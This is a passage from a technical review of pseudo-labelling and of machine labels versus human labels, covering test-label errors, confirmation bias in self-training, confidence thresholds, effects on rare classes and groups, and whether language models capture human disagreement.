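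These labels were a matter of interpretation, but people also accept wrong suggestions when there is a definite right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon dioxide emissions, telling them that an AI had taken the figures from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correction themselves. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

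*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a weaker effect in a test where two people labelled emotions in 40 texts. Hiding the model's answers lowered their agreement with the model only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer. Because the test was so small, it is much weaker evidence than the larger experiment.

### When the human test labels are wrong

Keeping the machine's answers away from the labellers avoids this bias, but human test labels still contain mistakes, and a model that is right where they are wrong loses points. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test with two classes are wrong. A perfect model would score 95%. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the test labels, its expected score is

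$$0.95a+0.05(1-a)=0.05+0.9a.$$

Models with true accuracies of 97% and 94% would score 92.3% and 89.6%. Both scores are too low, and the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.7, but the better model still scores higher.

The ranking can reverse if one model shares the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong labels. The 94% model makes 60 mistakes, and 50 of them match the wrong test labels because it learned them from training labels by the same people. Those 50 answers count as correct, so the model scores 99%. The 97% model still scores about 92%, nearly 7 points behind, although it is actually 3 points more accurate.

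This example is extreme, but crowd errors do cluster on particular kinds of item, and a network can learn them. When Xu and colleagues studied breath sounds, extra human training labels seemed to make their recogniser worse, but the result reversed after they corrected the test set.

An expert can check how serious the problem is by relabelling a sample. In Hakimi and colleagues' study of TikTok comments, the expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the comments where the workers were unanimous, but on only 71.8% of those where they were split. The doubtful test labels were mostly those the workers had disagreed on. The expert agreed with the crowd majority more often than with Qwen3.5 (88.3% versus 75.8%), which supports using the crowd's majority votes rather than that model's labels for the test.

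Hakimi and colleagues also rescored their students against probabilities estimated from the individual votes, so that disputed comments counted for less. The same three of the four students still did better with the large set of GPT-5.2 labels than with the crowd labels. This makes it less likely that majority voting produced the result, but rescoring can't correct mistakes that all the workers shared.

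### What a fair test needs

A fair test starts with training the same student model on the same examples with each source's labels, and repeating this from several random starting points. Independent experts should then label the test items without seeing either source's labels or knowing which student gave which answer. Neither source should influence which items go into the test.

If the measure is accuracy, the experts need to label only the items on which the two students disagree, because an item on which they agree can't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the students disagree on 80 of 1,000 items, each with two possible labels, and the experts side with the first student on 50 and the second on 30. The first student is then 2 percentage points more accurate. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

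Relabelling the test with an unrelated model is cheaper. Qwen models produced all the test labels in *Maya a1* (2026), and a Gemma model that labelled the same items blind agreed with 94% to 99% of those labels. This agreement shows that the labels weren't peculiar to Qwen, but two models can share a mistake. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with people working alone.

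Without expert labels, researchers can also check whether a model agrees with human labellers as well as the labellers agree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) turns this into a statistical test and tries it on 300 small photographs whose correct labels are known. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, 8 passed, and all 8 were at least as accurate as the average person. Of the 37 that failed, only one was that accurate. The method isn't suitable when people agree very little, so it can't be used for tasks like labelling cognitive distortions.

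None of the main studies meets all of these conditions. Hwang and colleagues' user test needed no test transcripts, but they report no repeated runs and gave the pseudo-label student an initial advantage. Carion and colleagues had three people annotate each test item, but their human-checked and machine-checked training labels both began as outlines drawn by their own image model. Hakimi and colleagues come closest. They compared the labels on the same comments and ran each of four students ten times, but the six workers who labelled the training comments also labelled the test.

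They also used GPT-5.2's answers to the single-question prompt to choose which comments people would label. The crowd rejected about half of the "hostile" labels from that prompt, so the workers weren't just repeating the model's judgments. Sharing workers between the training and test sets should, if anything, favour the students trained on crowd labels. In most cases, the students trained on GPT-5.2's labels still matched or beat them. This is more convincing than the same result on a test labelled by GPT-5.2 would have been.

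## When do a model's mistakes build up in its own labels?

A model's mistakes build up when it trains on its own predictions and has too little correct evidence to contradict the wrong ones. Retraining can remove random errors, but if the model gives most examples of one kind the same wrong label, retraining reinforces the error. The risk is greatest when the first teacher is weak, when it handles a class or group badly, and when the data are unlike its training examples.

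### How confirmation bias develops

Suppose a network has learned from a few labelled pictures, and it gives a picture of a dog a 60% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog. Confirmation bias can then develop as follows:

1. The picture enters the training set with the hard label "cat".
2. The loss is now lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 100%, so training pushes the probability up from 60%.
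3. The network treats similar pictures alike, so "cat" also becomes more likely for other dogs that look like this one.
4. In the next round, the network labels more of these dogs "cat", and with more confidence. Some of the labels now pass a threshold that would have excluded them before.

A soft label of 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" wouldn't push the network any further towards "cat", but it wouldn't correct the mistake either.

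Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this process on CIFAR-10 in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten passes, then used it to give soft labels to all the other images and updated those labels after every pass. One penalty made the network less likely to put every image in the same class. Another pushed each soft label towards a single class, so even soft labels could strengthen a mistake.

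This plain method had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled images and 52.4% with 500. In a later experiment with somewhat different settings, networks trained on the labelled images alone had error rates of 19.3% and 43.6%. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the method reduced errors with 4,000 labels and increased them with 500.

Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, called mixup, trains the network on blends of two images $x_p$ and $x_q$ and of their labels $y_p$ and $y_q$:

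$$x=\delta x_p+(1-\delta)x_q,\qquad y=\delta y_p+(1-\delta)y_q,$$

where $\delta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If 70% of a blend comes from a frog and 30% from a truck, the label is 70% "frog" and 30% "truck". This discourages the network from being completely certain of anything. The second remedy guarantees a minimum number of human-labelled images in each batch of 100, the group of images behind one update of the parameters. With 500 labels, a batch would otherwise contain only about one.

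| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% | 48.5% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% | 38.8% |

The remedies mattered most when labels were scarce, but more human labels per batch didn't always help. With 500 labels and a minimum of 64 per batch, the error rate rose to 19.4%, perhaps because the network saw the same few images too often. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network. One with a different design still had an error rate of 29.5% with 500 labels. That fell to 10.9% only after the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network during training and varied the colours of the images.

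### What a confidence threshold keeps

A confidence threshold is meant to keep wrong labels out of the training set. In an invented example, a teacher model labels 1,000 photographs, of which 600 show crows, 300 show ravens and 100 show rooks.

| Threshold | Labels kept | Share correct | "Crow" | "Raven" | "Rook" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 88.2% | 640 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 820 | 94.4% | 570 | 240 | 10 |
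| 0.95 | 600 | 98.0% | 450 | 150 | 0 |

The strictest threshold gives the most accurate labels, but none of them is "rook", so any rook that passes is mislabelled. A student trained on these 600 photographs will get better at recognising crows and ravens but less likely to label anything a rook, so rooks may fail to pass in the next round too. The overall accuracy of 98% does not reveal this problem.

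Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined a fixed threshold with distorted images. Their method labels a picture after a slight change, such as a flip or a small shift. If the confidence is at least 0.95, it trains the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. For a group of $n$ unlabelled pictures $u_b$, the loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\max(q_b)\ge\tau]\;H\big(\hat q_b,\;p(y\mid\mathcal A(u_b))\big).$$

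Here $q_b$ contains the class probabilities for the slightly changed picture, $\hat q_b$ is the most likely class, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\mathcal A(u_b)$ is the distorted copy. The bracket equals 1 if the label passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $H$ is the usual classification loss. The network recomputes a picture's label each time the picture is used, so an early mistake isn't permanent. Few labels pass early in training, when the network is least accurate.

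With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch had an error rate of about 5%, compared with about 40% for networks trained only on the labelled images. Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold on one set of 250 labels. The pseudo-label figures are from the end of training.

| Threshold | Pseudo-labels kept | Wrong among those kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
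| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

Low thresholds make results one or two points worse. Between 0.75 and 0.99, the differences are too small to mean much in a single run. Strict thresholds did far more harm in object detection, where a discarded box counts as background, than they do here, where a discarded picture is left out of that update.

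### Thresholds for each class

A fixed threshold works less well when some classes are much harder than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, therefore lowered the threshold for classes that few confident labels reach. Let $\sigma(c)$ be the number of unlabelled pictures that the network puts in class $c$ with confidence above the usual threshold $\tau$. Once the network is confident about enough of the pictures, the threshold for class $c$ is

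$$\tau(c)=\frac{\beta(c)}{2-\beta(c)}\,\tau,\qquad \beta(c)=\frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_{k}\sigma(k)}.$$

In the bird example, 450 "crow" labels, 150 "raven" labels and no "rook" labels pass the 0.95 threshold. The values of $\beta$ are 1, 1/3 and 0, so the thresholds become 0.95, 0.19 and 0. All 300 "raven" labels and all 60 "rook" labels now enter the training set. If 258 of the "raven" labels and 39 of the "rook" labels are correct, overall label accuracy falls from 98% to 91%. FlexMatch accepts more wrong labels to keep every class in training.

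With four labels per class on CIFAR-100, this trade cut the error rate from 46.4% with FixMatch to 39.9%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised the error rate from 3.8% to 8.2% with 40 labels and from 2.0% to 6.7% with 1,000. This may be because FlexMatch treats a low count as a sign that a class is hard. That makes sense only if the classes are about equally common, and some digits may be more common than others in house numbers.

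*FreeMatch* (2022) also adjusts the overall threshold, setting it to a running average of the network's confidence. *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that this admits more data early in training and excludes more wrong labels later. But if the network has become confident in its mistakes, those wrong labels will pass a higher threshold too, so no rule based on confidence alone can fully prevent confirmation bias.

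Another approach corrects the predictions before applying the threshold. Sohn and colleagues multiplied each class's probability by its share of the labelled data divided by its share of the network's recent predictions, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. If rooks make up 10% of the labels but only 5% of recent predictions, this doubles the probability of "rook" before rescaling. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the correction reduced FixMatch's error rate from about 50% to 40%, similar to FlexMatch's. It requires the labelled data to reflect how common each class is.

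### A weak first teacher

Sohn and colleagues also trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with only one labelled image per class. They chose four sets of ten images at random and trained on each set four times. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85% and depended more on the choice of images than on chance differences between runs.

They then sorted the images by how typical they were of their class and drew new sets from different parts of the ranking. With the most typical images, median accuracy was 78%. With images from the middle of the ranking, it was 65%. With the least typical images, it was 10%, no better than guessing. Every set had ten correct labels, so correct labels aren't enough if they come from examples that tell the network little about the rest of the class. (The ranking came from models trained on all the labels, so it isn't a practical way to choose examples.)

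*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise found that confirmation bias was worse with fewer labels, and that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training improved the final model. Someone who can afford only a few human labels should therefore choose carefully which examples to have labeled.

### Rare classes and disadvantaged groups

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured who gains from unlabelled data with a "benefit ratio":

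$$BR=\frac{a_{\text{semi}}-a_{\text{base}}}{a_{\text{ideal}}-a_{\text{base}}}.$$

For a given class or group, $a_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy after training on the few human labels, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is accuracy after adding the unlabelled data, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is accuracy after training with a correct label for every example. If these are 60%, 80% and 90%, the ratio is 2/3. If they are 40%, 37% and 80%, it is about −0.08, which means the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for this group.

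In one experiment, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a method called MixMatch, using 25 labels per class. Accuracy rose steadily on automobiles, which the network already recognised well, but stayed low on dogs. When the labels for five classes, including dogs, were cut to 12 each, accuracy on dogs fell during training. Dogs were rare only among the labelled pictures, so the result could differ for a class that is also rare in the unlabelled data.

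Unlabelled examples help because more data makes the model less dependent on a few chance examples, but wrong pseudo-labels work against this. Zhu and colleagues derive upper limits on the error with and without unlabelled data. Comparing these limits gives an approximate benefit ratio of

$$1-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{C/N_L}-\sqrt{C/N}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of wrong labels in the combined data for the group, $N_L$ is the number of human-labelled examples, $N$ is the total number of examples, and $C$ is a constant, about 8.8 for limits that hold with 95% probability. With 100 human labels and 10,000 total examples, the denominator is about 0.27. The ratio is then 0.62 if 10% of the labels are wrong and −0.13 if 30% are wrong. Since the formula compares limits and not actual errors, it is more useful for explaining why gains are unequal than for predicting their size.

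The same pattern can affect groups of people. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments, some of which mentioned people's race, and calculated separate ratios for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of four groups. With 400 labelled comments chosen at random, three of the eight ratios were negative, including those for non-toxic comments that mentioned Black and Latino people. Giving the groups equal weight in the labelled and unlabelled data left one negative ratio. Doubling the number of labels as well made all eight positive, between 4% and 25%. Individual ratios varied erratically between settings, so the reduced inequality is better evidence than any one group's result.

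### Data unlike the training data

A teacher model can be accurate on its original data and still produce bad labels for new data. *Pay Attention to CTC* (Haliassos, Mira and Petridis, 2026) examines this in USR, a system that learns to transcribe speech from sound, video of the speaker's lips, or both. USR's teacher is a running average of its student, so mistakes the student learns pass back into the teacher's next labels.

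USR produces transcripts in two ways. The first uses an output, trained with a method called CTC, to predict a piece of text or a "blank" independently for each moment of the recording. The second uses a decoder, which generates the transcript piece by piece, based on what it has already generated. The decoder is more accurate on familiar speech, but one mistake can cause errors throughout the rest of the transcript.

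The labelled recordings lasted at most about 6 seconds, while some unlabelled ones lasted 24. The decoder's error rate rose sharply on recordings longer than the labelled ones. It rose more than in a similar system that didn't train on its own labels, which suggests that self-training made the problem worse. Haliassos and colleagues show transcripts in which USR skipped whole sentences or repeated a phrase over and over, but they don't report how often each happened.

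In self-training, a student model trained on transcripts with missing words learns to skip speech. Confidence scores for each written word can't reveal these omissions, because a missing word has no score.

The new version, USR 2.0, often gives the decoder the CTC transcript as its preceding text instead of the decoder's own output. It also trains the decoder to predict the CTC labels. The table gives word error rates on unfamiliar data, with both systems always choosing the likeliest next piece of text.

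| Test data | USR | USR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, sound only | 25.3% | 15.4% |
| Web video, lips only | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| Web video, sound and lips | 34.7% | 25.0% |

Whisper produced the correct answers for the last row, so those figures partly measure agreement with another model.

When Haliassos and colleagues trained both outputs only on the decoder's labels, the error rate was 2.8% on familiar speech and 52.3% on unfamiliar speech. When they relied on the CTC transcript instead, the rates were 3.2% and 24.2%. Testing only on familiar speech would have favored the decoder's labels and hidden their higher error rate on unfamiliar speech.

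### Why soft labels can collapse

In *Continuous Soft Pseudo-Labeling in ASR* (2022), Likhomanenko, Collobert and colleagues found that soft labels were less safe than hard ones for a speech recogniser that continually updated its own labels, even though soft labels keep the teacher's uncertainty. With soft labels, the recogniser could end up predicting a blank for every moment of every recording.

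The collapse is possible because the soft-label loss compares the model's output with its own recent predictions, one moment at a time. If both are blank everywhere, they match almost perfectly and the loss is close to zero. A hard label is a complete transcript, such as "cat", and the model must produce all three letters in order, though their timing can vary. Likhomanenko and colleagues think this requirement prevents the collapse. Earlier systems that used hard labels could still drift towards empty transcripts, so the recogniser kept training on some stored labels from earlier versions of itself.

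They trained on either 100 or 10 hours of labelled audiobooks, plus 860 hours without labels. The table gives word error rates on difficult recordings, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 100 labelled hours | 10 labelled hours |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled speech only | 18.1% | 58.4% |
| With hard pseudo-labels | 8.2% | 19.3% |
| With soft pseudo-labels | 9.5% | training failed |
| With both kinds | 8.7% | 20.4% |

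Soft labels worked with 100 labelled hours only when the stored labels changed more slowly. Penalties meant to keep the predictions varied delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. But soft labels were stable with a fixed teacher, so the danger comes from combining them with a teacher that keeps learning from them.

The hard-label results also show that a model can improve a lot even when its first teacher is weak. With 10 labelled hours alone, a speech recogniser would have got 58% of words wrong, but after learning from its own transcripts it got only 19% wrong. Ten hours of speech contain many examples of every common sound, which may make them a better starting point than ten unusual photographs.

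### Do pseudo-labels still help pretrained models?

Most of these image methods date from when researchers trained networks from scratch. Today, they usually start with a model already trained on millions of images. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether unlabelled data still helps such models. They used the pretrained models CLIP and DINOv2 on six tasks, including recognising satellite images, grading eye disease and estimating distances from a car. Each task had between 1 and 80 labels per class.

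They adapted each model by training a small number of parameters with either LoRA or AdaptFormer. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 combinations of task and number of labels.

| Model and technique | Human labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | Own pseudo-labels | Pooled pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
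| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch did worse than training on the human labels alone in every row, and FlexMatch did worse in three of the four. These averages combine tasks with very different results. With one label per class on satellite images, a related method called SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 79%. On estimating distances, it lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 72% to 28%. The researchers chose each method's settings without extra labels, which is realistic but may have disadvantaged methods with more settings to adjust.

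A single round of training on a model's own pseudo-labels made little difference on average to three of the four versions and harmed the fourth. Pooling worked much better. All four adapted models label every picture, and the student learns from the average of their votes, without a threshold. If three models choose "forest" and one chooses "river", the label is 75% "forest" and 25% "river". Models trained differently often make different mistakes, so their votes can correct errors that one model would repeat if it learned from its own labels.

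Part of this gain comes from information from the other pretrained model. For DINOv2 with LoRA, the gain over human labels was 5.2 points when the researchers pooled all four versions, but only 0.7 points when they pooled the two versions of the same pretrained model. For CLIP with LoRA, the gain was 4.8 points with four versions and 3.6 with two, so most of it didn't depend on a second pretrained model.

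Pseudo-labels can still help pretrained speech models, especially on harder tasks. Haliassos and colleagues compared USR 2.0 with BRAVEn, a pretrained system that learned to transcribe from 30 hours of labelled speech. The large version of USR 2.0 had a word error rate of 23.7% in lip reading, compared with 30.8% for the large version of BRAVEn. Both had a rate of 2.3% on ordinary audio.

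## What is lost when one machine label replaces many human opinions?

A single label can't show that people disagree about an example. In experiments on small photographs, networks trained on the full spread of human votes gave much more realistic probabilities than those trained on one label per image, though they were only slightly more accurate. Language models can partly predict which texts will divide people, but in tests so far they have been poor at predicting what share of people will choose each label.

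### When the best label is a spread of answers

Some examples have no single right label. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide, and some are too blurred for anyone to be sure what they show. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, report that among pictures officially labelled "cat", the share of people who chose "cat" ranges from 4% to 100%. People can also disagree about whether a joke is offensive, even when they all read it clearly, because their standards differ. Disagreement about a blurred picture is information about the picture, while disagreement about a joke is information about its audience.

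Suppose a dataset contains 100 very similar jokes, and 60% of people find each one offensive. If a different person labels each joke, about 60 of the labels will be "offensive", and a network trained on them will learn to give "offensive" a probability of about 60%. If a model instead gives all 100 jokes the more common answer, the network will learn a probability of 100%.

Both networks choose the same top answer, so they are equally accurate, but only the one trained on human labels has learned that four people in ten disagree. The machine's labels are consistent, which removes people's random mistakes but also the minority's opinion. This loss can happen even if the human dataset has only one vote per joke.

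### Training on every vote

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 votes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, about 51 for each. Mechanical Turk workers each labelled 200 images for $1.50. The researchers called the result CIFAR-10H and used the share of votes for each class as a soft label.

They trained eight network designs on 9,000 of these images at a time, with either the soft labels or the official hard ones. They then tested the networks on CIFAR-10's usual training images, where average accuracy was 83.5% with hard labels and 84.5% with soft labels. On a set of less similar pictures, where a zebra counted as a horse and a gazelle as a deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Soft labels also reduced the loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, by 29% on the first set and 38% on the second. Networks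 trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

Any soft label might discourage overconfidence, so Peterson and colleagues also compared different kinds. They first trained the networks on the 50,000 ordinary training images, then continued training them with one of five kinds of label for the CIFAR-10H images. The table gives the loss averaged over the eight network designs, and lower is better.

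| Labels in the second stage | Loss against human votes | Loss against official labels, newly collected images |
|---|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Official labels blended by mixup | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Average votes for the whole class | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Votes for each image | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| One of the image's votes, redrawn at random on each pass | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Even perfect predictions would have a loss of about 0.17 in the first column, because the votes are spread out. This figure follows from the average spread that *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports for the same images. Training on the votes for each image brought the networks' predictions much closer to people's votes. On the newly collected images, however, it worked hardly better than training on class averages. Most of the benefit there seems to come from knowing which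 classes people confuse, such as cats and dogs, and that could be learned from a much smaller sample of votes.

Peterson and colleagues also tested a machine substitute for the votes by combining the predictions of all eight networks from before the second stage. The combined predictions had a loss of 0.41 against the human votes, which was better than any of those networks alone but worse than the 0.31 reached by training on votes. The comparison isn't equal, because the combined networks had not seen the extra 9,000 images and the researchers didn't train a student on the combined predictions.

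The title's claim about robustness needs qualifying, because training on human votes gave the networks little protection against a stronger attack. In one test, the researchers changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. Average accuracy was 21% for networks trained on official labels and 25% for those trained on human votes, and three of the eight designs gained nothing. Training on votes roughly halved the loss, which means the networks were less confident in their wrong answers. The stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 0% with official labels and 1% with votes.

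### More images or more votes?

A project that collects fifty votes on one image could instead collect one vote on each of fifty images. Schmarje and colleagues studied this choice with ten image datasets, which ranged from 310 to 15,000 images and included plankton, MRI scans and injured pigs' tails. People agreed with the majority label 95% of the time on CIFAR-10H but only 65% of the time on the pigs' tails, even though those labellers knew the subject well.

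The researchers gave 20 methods some of the human votes and used each to produce improved labels. They then trained a fixed student model on each method's labels and measured how far its probabilities were from the full set of votes. As a baseline, they trained the student on those same partial votes, unchanged.

Accuracy rose from about 55% to 69% as the researchers labelled more images, until every image had one vote. Ten votes per image raised it only to about 72%. With a budget equal to one vote per image, pseudo-labelling was most accurate when the votes covered as many images as possible. But when the method used vote shares as soft labels, the student's probabilities were closer to people's if the researchers instead bought five votes on a fifth of the images, or ten votes on a tenth.

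The next table shows how four methods changed the gap between the student's probabilities and the human votes, compared with the baseline. The figures are medians over the datasets, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | One vote on a tenth of images | One vote on every image | Ten votes on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels from hard labels | −0.30 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| Pseudo-labels from vote shares | −0.28 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
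| DivideMix | −0.21 | −0.03 | +0.16 |
| ELR+, a method for noisy labels | −0.16 | −0.13 | +0.15 |

Pseudo-labels helped a lot when human votes were scarce. With ten votes per image, none of the four methods did better than using the votes unchanged, and three made the student model's probabilities clearly less like people's. DivideMix, which repaired most of the damage from crowd errors on CIFAR-10, treats a minority vote as a mistake to correct.

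The last column is somewhat unfair to the methods because Schmarje and colleagues had tuned the student for unchanged labels with ten votes per image, but ran every method with standard settings. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Can language models predict how people divide?

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested language models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. The models received the same guidelines as the human labellers, and the prompt told them to consider why people might disagree. The researchers either asked the models what share of people would choose a label or sampled ten answers and counted the labels.

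Stating the share came closer to the human shares than sampling did in 92.5% of 120 comparisons, although sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. A method that gives the most accurate single label may therefore be a bad way to measure disagreement.

If a share $p$ of people choose a label, the variance of their votes is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for an even split. Ni and colleagues measured how well the variance predicted by language models correlated with the human variance on 1,000 examples per task. They compared these models with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they trained on thousands of examples with several human votes each.

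| Task | Best language model | DeBERTa trained on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Positive emotion | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Negative emotion | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.23 | 0.02 |

The small model did better than the language models on four of the five tasks, even though each language-model figure is the best of 30 combinations of model and prompt. The language models did much better on chatbot answers, so human votes don't guarantee better results.

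The results were worse on examples that divided people most, where between a third and half of the labellers were in the minority. Averaged over model sizes, the stated shares were off by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and prompt. Always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 17 points on these examples. The best combinations were off by 16 to 18 points, so they did about as well as a constant answer. (The models didn't know that these examples were contested, and a constant answer would be useless for finding contested examples in a mixed set.)

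On the contested examples, models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers matched human opinions more closely than their ordinary counterparts in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases and found that the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. However, asking ordinary models to reason step by step helped.

Newer but fairly small models also matched human disagreement poorly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 answers per text from four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On 2,000 Reddit comments with 28 possible labels, the spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human votes, at 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a small network trained on human labels for the same collection, reached 0.47. Each comment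 had only three to five human votes, so the human spread was a rough estimate, which would lower all of these correlations. RoBERTa may also have been trained on some of the test comments.

Agreement between the models and people varied greatly by emotion. They usually agreed about gratitude, which commenters often express in plain words, but hardly ever about "realization", which a reader has to infer from context.

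Comparing different language models gives a more favourable result, because the models disagreed more on texts that also divided human annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three doctoral students labelled 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. The study measured disagreement among the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that chose a given label. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts the students labelled unanimously and 0.25 for texts that split them. An 11-to-2 split among the models would give a similar value, about 0.26. The other seven tasks showed the same pattern.

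Disagreement between models is a useful sign that people will disagree too. But an 11-to-2 split among models doesn't mean that 85% of the public is on one side, and three students from one university can't show how the public divides either.

The same study shows that some disagreement isn't worth preserving. Much of the disagreement among the three students on one task came from vague instructions. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64.

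### Being unsure is different from being divided

Pseudo-labels can be soft, giving a probability for each possible label, and researchers can sample a language model as often as they like. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that a language model's probabilities improve regression estimates that also draw on human labels. But a probability of 60% can express either uncertainty about the correct label or an estimate that 60% of people would choose it.

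Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, distinguish them by how we would check them. If the probability expresses the model's confidence, then among all the predictions made with confidence $q$, a share $q$ should be correct:

$$P(\text{prediction correct}\mid \text{confidence}=q)=q.$$

If it describes human opinion, then for each example $x$, the probability $f(k;x)$ of label $k$ should equal the share of people who would choose that label:

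$$f(k;x)=P(\text{a person chooses }k\mid x).$$

A model's confidence can match its accuracy without matching how much people disagree. For example, a model might give "crow" a probability of 60% for each of 100 sharp photographs, 60 of which do show crows. Its confidence is accurate, but ornithologists would agree about every picture. Better training should move these probabilities towards 0% or 100%. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, however, even a perfect model of that audience should still give "offensive" a probability of 60%.

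Scoring a model against the majority label can also hide disagreement. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which people split 60 to 40. A model with 100% confidence in the majority label would be perfectly calibrated by this measure, but its confidence would leave out the 40% who disagreed.

Repeated sampling doesn't solve this problem. Drawing 1,000 answers from one model gives a precise estimate of that model's probabilities, but no new information about people. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the answers vary more, but not necessarily on the texts that people disagree about. When Inoshita and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini's answers came slightly closer to the human votes overall, but the correlation between how much the model's answers varied on each text and how much the human votes varied stayed at about 0.21.

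Singh and Pakrashi looked for the same link in images by training eight networks on hard labels. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks agreed but the human voters were divided. This figure exaggerates the difference, because a single dissenter among about 51 people counted as division. If every person and every network independently gave the usual answer 98% of the time, all 51 people would agree on 36% of images and all eight networks on 85%. The actual figures were 35.7% and 83.5%.

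Single networks' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and at 0.41 to 0.55 on photographs of facial expressions. Confidence thresholds did little to remove contested images. Selecting only images with an average confidence above 0.95 kept 84% of CIFAR-10H. On a scale from 0 to 1, human disagreement averaged 0.057 on those images, compared with 0.075 on the whole set. Many contested images would therefore enter a student model's training set with one confident label.

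Training can bring a model's probabilities closer to human opinion, but the known methods need human votes to learn from. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a language model to output a confidence that matches how strongly people agreed. Inoshita and colleagues used votes on other texts to adjust the answers of four models. This reduced the distance from human opinion by 12% to 14% for three of them, but all three remained much further from human opinion than RoBERTa.

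Losing the spread of human opinions has little effect on a student model that only has to choose the most likely class, as the small accuracy gains from extra votes suggest. The loss matters more when someone will act on the model's probabilities. For example, a moderation team that reviews only low-confidence predictions will see fewer of the contested comments if the student learned from one confident label for each.

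It also matters who is in the minority. If the 40% who find a joke offensive are mostly the people it mocks, a student trained on majority labels will repeatedly be wrong for that group. A soft label of 60% doesn't show this either, since it would be the same if the disagreement were unrelated to group membership. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to record who gave each vote.

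## How should human and machine labels be combined?

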